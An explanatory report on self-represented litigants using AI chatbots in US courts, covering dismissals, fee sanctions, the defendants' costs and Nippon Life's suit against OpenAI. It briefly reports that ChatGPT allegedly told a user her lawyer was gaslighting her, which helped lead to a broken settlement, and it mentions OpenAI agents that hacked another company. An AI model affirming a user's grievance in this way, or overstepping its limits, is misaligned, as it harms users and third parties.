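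Nan Zhong's lawsuits are better evidence, because his opponents have lawyers. Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son, who had a grade average of 3.97 and an SAT score of 1590. He contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations, but none took the case. In early 2025 he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. He told Law360 Pulse that AI is "a game changer" for people who, like him, speak English as a second language and have no legal training. He has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. The ruling means only that some of his claims are plausible, but most people who sue without a lawyer do not get that far.

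AI may have caused another plaintiff to lose a good claim. James Tyminski, a defense lawyer in Ohio, described a woman who sued one of his firm's clients and filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks AI helped write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski believes that with a lawyer she "would have recovered something". Lawyers have an interest in saying that people need them, but Tyminski was on the other side and had no reason to exaggerate the strength of her claim.

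Litigants can also end up owing money. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) describes a Chinese man who claimed the rights to single-character internet addresses such as a.com. In December 2025 a federal judge in California ordered him to pay more than $66,000 of his opponents' legal fees, far more than the fines that other self-represented people have received for false citations. The judge found that he had filed duplicate motions and kept citing invented cases after apologizing for them. He had been pressing his claim since at least 2008, so it did not originate with a chatbot, but using one probably increased the fees he owed.

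### Whether help with drafting gives people access to justice

Supporters of AI for self-represented people start from the shortage of affordable lawyers. If the warehouse worker's claim is worth $15,000, a lawyer who takes a third of the winnings would earn at most $5,000 for perhaps 60 hours of work, and nothing if the claim failed. Few lawyers would accept the case. Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor whom Pierga interviewed, saw as a law clerk how people without lawyers struggled to make arguments in the form courts require. AI can help with that, and he thinks on balance it gives people access to the legal system that they would not otherwise have. The Seventh Circuit also sees "great overall promise" in AI, although it wrote this while warning self-represented people about errors.

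Going to court can also matter to people who lose. According to a long line of research cited by Cohen-Sasson, people value being heard by an official who must respond to them, whatever the result.

Cohen-Sasson replies that chatbots have expanded "access to drafting" more than access to remedies. A well-written complaint gets the worker into court, but to win she needs facts that amount to a legal claim and, later, evidence to prove them. His dismissal figures support this view only if the gap remains in a fair comparison of older and newer cases.

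Filing a weak complaint can also leave people worse off than not filing. The worker would lose the $405 filing fee and months of her time. If a court dismissed her claim on its merits, she generally could not bring it again, even if she later found a lawyer and better evidence. This risk is the strongest objection to chatbots that encourage people to sue, because a person who waits can still file until the deadline passes.

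Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that it has not been proven that AI brings people to court who would otherwise have stayed away. Both sides of the argument assume that it does. If the additional plaintiffs would have sued anyway, chatbots have changed how they write without widening access to the courts.

Even people who use AI skillfully can lose. Matthew Brown defended himself, largely without a lawyer, against a securities lawsuit by the US government, using a network of language models and specialized AI agents for research, drafting and preparing to question witnesses. Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026) reproduces the abstract of his study of the case. The court ruled against him on part of the question of liability before trial, and the penalties were still undecided in September 2026. Brown concludes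 that AI lets people handle more of a case themselves but does not give them the power of a large institution. He also warns that the software's low price hides how much time and technical skill it demands and how much risk of error it carries. Most people who turn to a free chatbot could not build anything like his system.

### What the other side pays

According to Strom, Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, found that pro se (self-represented) employment lawsuits rose 49% in 2025. Seyfarth Shaw, another employers' firm, found that pro se suits under the federal fair housing law rose 69% in the first nine months of that year.

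Kristin White, a partner at Fisher Phillips, estimates that these cases cost employers 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim, because the plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over evidence. Minh Vu, a Seyfarth partner who defends businesses against disability-access claims, told Strom about opponents who responded to her filings within an hour. Plaintiffs who rely on a chatbot have no hourly lawyer's fees to discourage them from contesting everything.

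These are impressions from lawyers who earn their living defending such cases, and the docket data support only part of them. Before AI, the average pro se case produced fewer early docket entries than the average case with lawyers. By spring 2025 it produced slightly more, which fits the direction White and Vu report, but the difference was only slight. The entry counts leave out letters, settlement talks and documents the two sides exchange without filing, so they could miss much of the cost.

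Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so defendants usually cannot recover their costs even if they win. That gives them a reason to settle weak claims cheaply, which probably explains some of the additional settlements. Such a payment helps the plaintiff but does not mean that the legal system recognized a valid claim.

Lee (2026) reports in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* that companies that collect mortgage payments are also seeing invented citations and long-discredited arguments in lawsuits by people without lawyers.

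Shah and Levy worry most about federal agencies. A plaintiff can now write a complaint at almost no cost, but the agency still needs a government lawyer to answer it, so unanswered cases could pile up. They argue that pro se filing has grown most in civil rights, immigration and benefits cases, which they say are disproportionately suits against the federal government. But many civil rights suits are against private employers or local police, and Cohen-Sasson found that the pro se share of Social Security and immigration cases fell. The worry is better founded for suits over immigration delays, although an agency can end many of those by making the overdue decision.

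Government lawyers who use AI face the same risks. Strom mentions a lawyer in a federal prosecutor's office in North Carolina who said he was resigning over quotations that AI had invented in a brief.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

Nippon Life (2026), a US insurer owned by a Japanese company of the same name, is trying to recover its costs from OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot. Its complaint, filed in Chicago's federal court on 4 March 2026, accuses OpenAI of helping Graciela Dela Torre break a settlement.

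Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon Life through her employer. The insurer stopped her benefits in November 2021, and she sued with the help of lawyers. In January 2024 she settled, accepting a payment and giving up all further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he explained that the settlement ruled this out. Nippon Life alleges that she then uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and was told that he was.

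One litigant fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen her case against Nippon Life. The court denied it on 13 February 2025, according to National Law Review, but she had begun a second lawsuit the day before. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), an opinion piece by two lawyers, counts 74 filings in the two cases. Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for $300,000 to cover its losses, or about $4,000 per filing, plus $10 million in punitive damages and an order forbidding OpenAI to practice law.

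The insurer makes three claims:

- OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract.
- It practiced law without a license.
- It helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process.

To win its contract claim, Nippon Life must prove that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally persuaded Dela Torre to break it. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* quotes the complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT "was aware of the settlement agreement". OpenAI replies that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent the law requires. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that Nippon Life should pursue the people who misuse the chatbot.

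Nippon Life answers that the defendant is OpenAI, not the chatbot. It argues that the way OpenAI trained the model showed the company's intent, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors users. It also points to OpenAI's report on an incident in which its AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which Nippon Life considers hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI's models only predict words.

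Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it also tells the court that ChatGPT "advances access to justice". Those positions don't really conflict, since a book of legal forms can also help people without containing any information about them. But a form book cannot read a woman's letters and tell her that her lawyer is misleading her. Kalish argues that a friend without a law license who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken Illinois law.

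The claim of practicing law without a license also has weaknesses. Nippon Life relies on a statute written for unlicensed individuals rather than a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. Illinois courts also originally justified the licensing rule as a way to protect clients from incompetent help, and the client here would be Dela Torre, not Nippon Life, the company she sued.

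By 9 October 2026 both sides had filed their arguments on OpenAI's motion to dismiss, and there seems to have been no ruling by early December. If Nippon Life wins, other people who run up legal bills against AI-assisted opponents could seek compensation from a company that can afford to pay. But AI companies might respond by making their chatbots refuse legal questions, which would leave someone like Zhong without help while his opponents kept their lawyers. Banning legal advice only in the terms of use seems to have less effect. According to the complaint, OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to forbid the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Yet AI text was still becoming more common in federal complaints in early 2026.

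### Whether penalties keep people from filing

No published study seems to measure how many people stay out of court because they fear a penalty. Someone who decides not to sue after reading about a $5,000 fine leaves no record.

The risk of a monetary penalty has been low so far. According to Strom, by March 2026 Charlotin's database listed at least 24 self-represented people in the United States who had received monetary penalties in AI cases. Federal courts received about 100,000 non-prisoner pro se filings in fiscal years 2023 to 2025, so even if all 24 penalties came from federal courts, there was only about one for every 4,000 filings. The rate must be higher among people who used AI, and the database misses some cases, but few litigants can have known anyone who had to pay.

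Filings kept rising during those years, but the full-year counts end in September 2025, and courts imposed more than half of the 24 penalties after November 2025. Any deterrent effect would therefore be visible only in later data, and researchers would have to separate it from the effects of other changes.

Some people are not deterred. The man who owed $66,000 appealed with a 456-page brief. Most of it was motions he had already filed, including at least two that the trial judge had criticized for invented citations.

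Cautious people with good claims may be easier to scare off. Zhong said his opponents' lawyers threatened to make him pay their fees, and that AI helped him push back. A plaintiff without that help might have believed the threat and dropped the case. Court self-help centers could ask visitors why they decided not to sue, although people who fear a fine may never visit one.
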